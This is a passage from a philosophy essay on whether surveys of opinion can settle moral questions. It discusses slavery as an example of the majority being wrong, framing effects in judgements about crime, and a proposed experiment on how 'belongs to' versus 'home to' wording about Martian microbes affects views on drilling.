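Even a perfect survey of opinion about Mars would not show whether the majority was right. If common opinion decided such questions, slavery would have been right wherever enough people accepted it. Starmans and Friedman mention slaveholders in the American South who called the people they enslaved "unfit for freedom", and Aristotle, who thought some people were slaves by nature. Slaveholders used the same principle as the participants in the autonomy experiments, that nobody can own a being who is able to run its own life, but they were wrong about who had that ability. They also helped make their claim look true by punishing people who tried to act freely, much as a cage made the deer look owned.

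Opinion can still matter to a moral argument. Philosophers often rely on judgements about cases, as Nozick did with the tomato juice, Kianpour with the stolen paintings and Stoner with the bottle in the lake. Each expected readers to react as he did, and a survey can test whether they do. If half of them saw nothing wrong with smashing crystals in a remote cave, Stoner would need another argument. Their disagreement wouldn't prove him wrong, because they might be overlooking something, but he could no longer say that most people already accept the principle.

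Experiments can also show when something irrelevant influences a judgement. Someone who wants more police when crime in Addison is called "a beast" and better schools when it is called "a virus" is responding to the metaphor rather than to any difference in the crime itself. That person has reason to distrust both answers and look at the evidence again.

Researchers could test Sagan's sentence in the same way. Two groups would read about microbes under a Martian crater and a company's plan to drill there. The text would say that the crater *belongs to* the microbes for one group and that it is *home to* them for the other. Both groups would then say whether the company should drill. If the effect were as large as the 7.6-point gap between beast and virus, researchers would need about 660 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

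If the first group objected more, some of its members might have taken "belongs to" as a legal fact, for instance that a treaty had given the microbes title, which would be a good reason to answer differently. To rule this out, the researchers would have to tell both groups that no such law existed. If the gap remained, the wording would be affecting people who had the same information. That would support the charge that ownership language biases people, but it wouldn't show which group had judged the drilling correctly. "Belongs" might have made the first group too strict, or "home" might have made the second too lenient.
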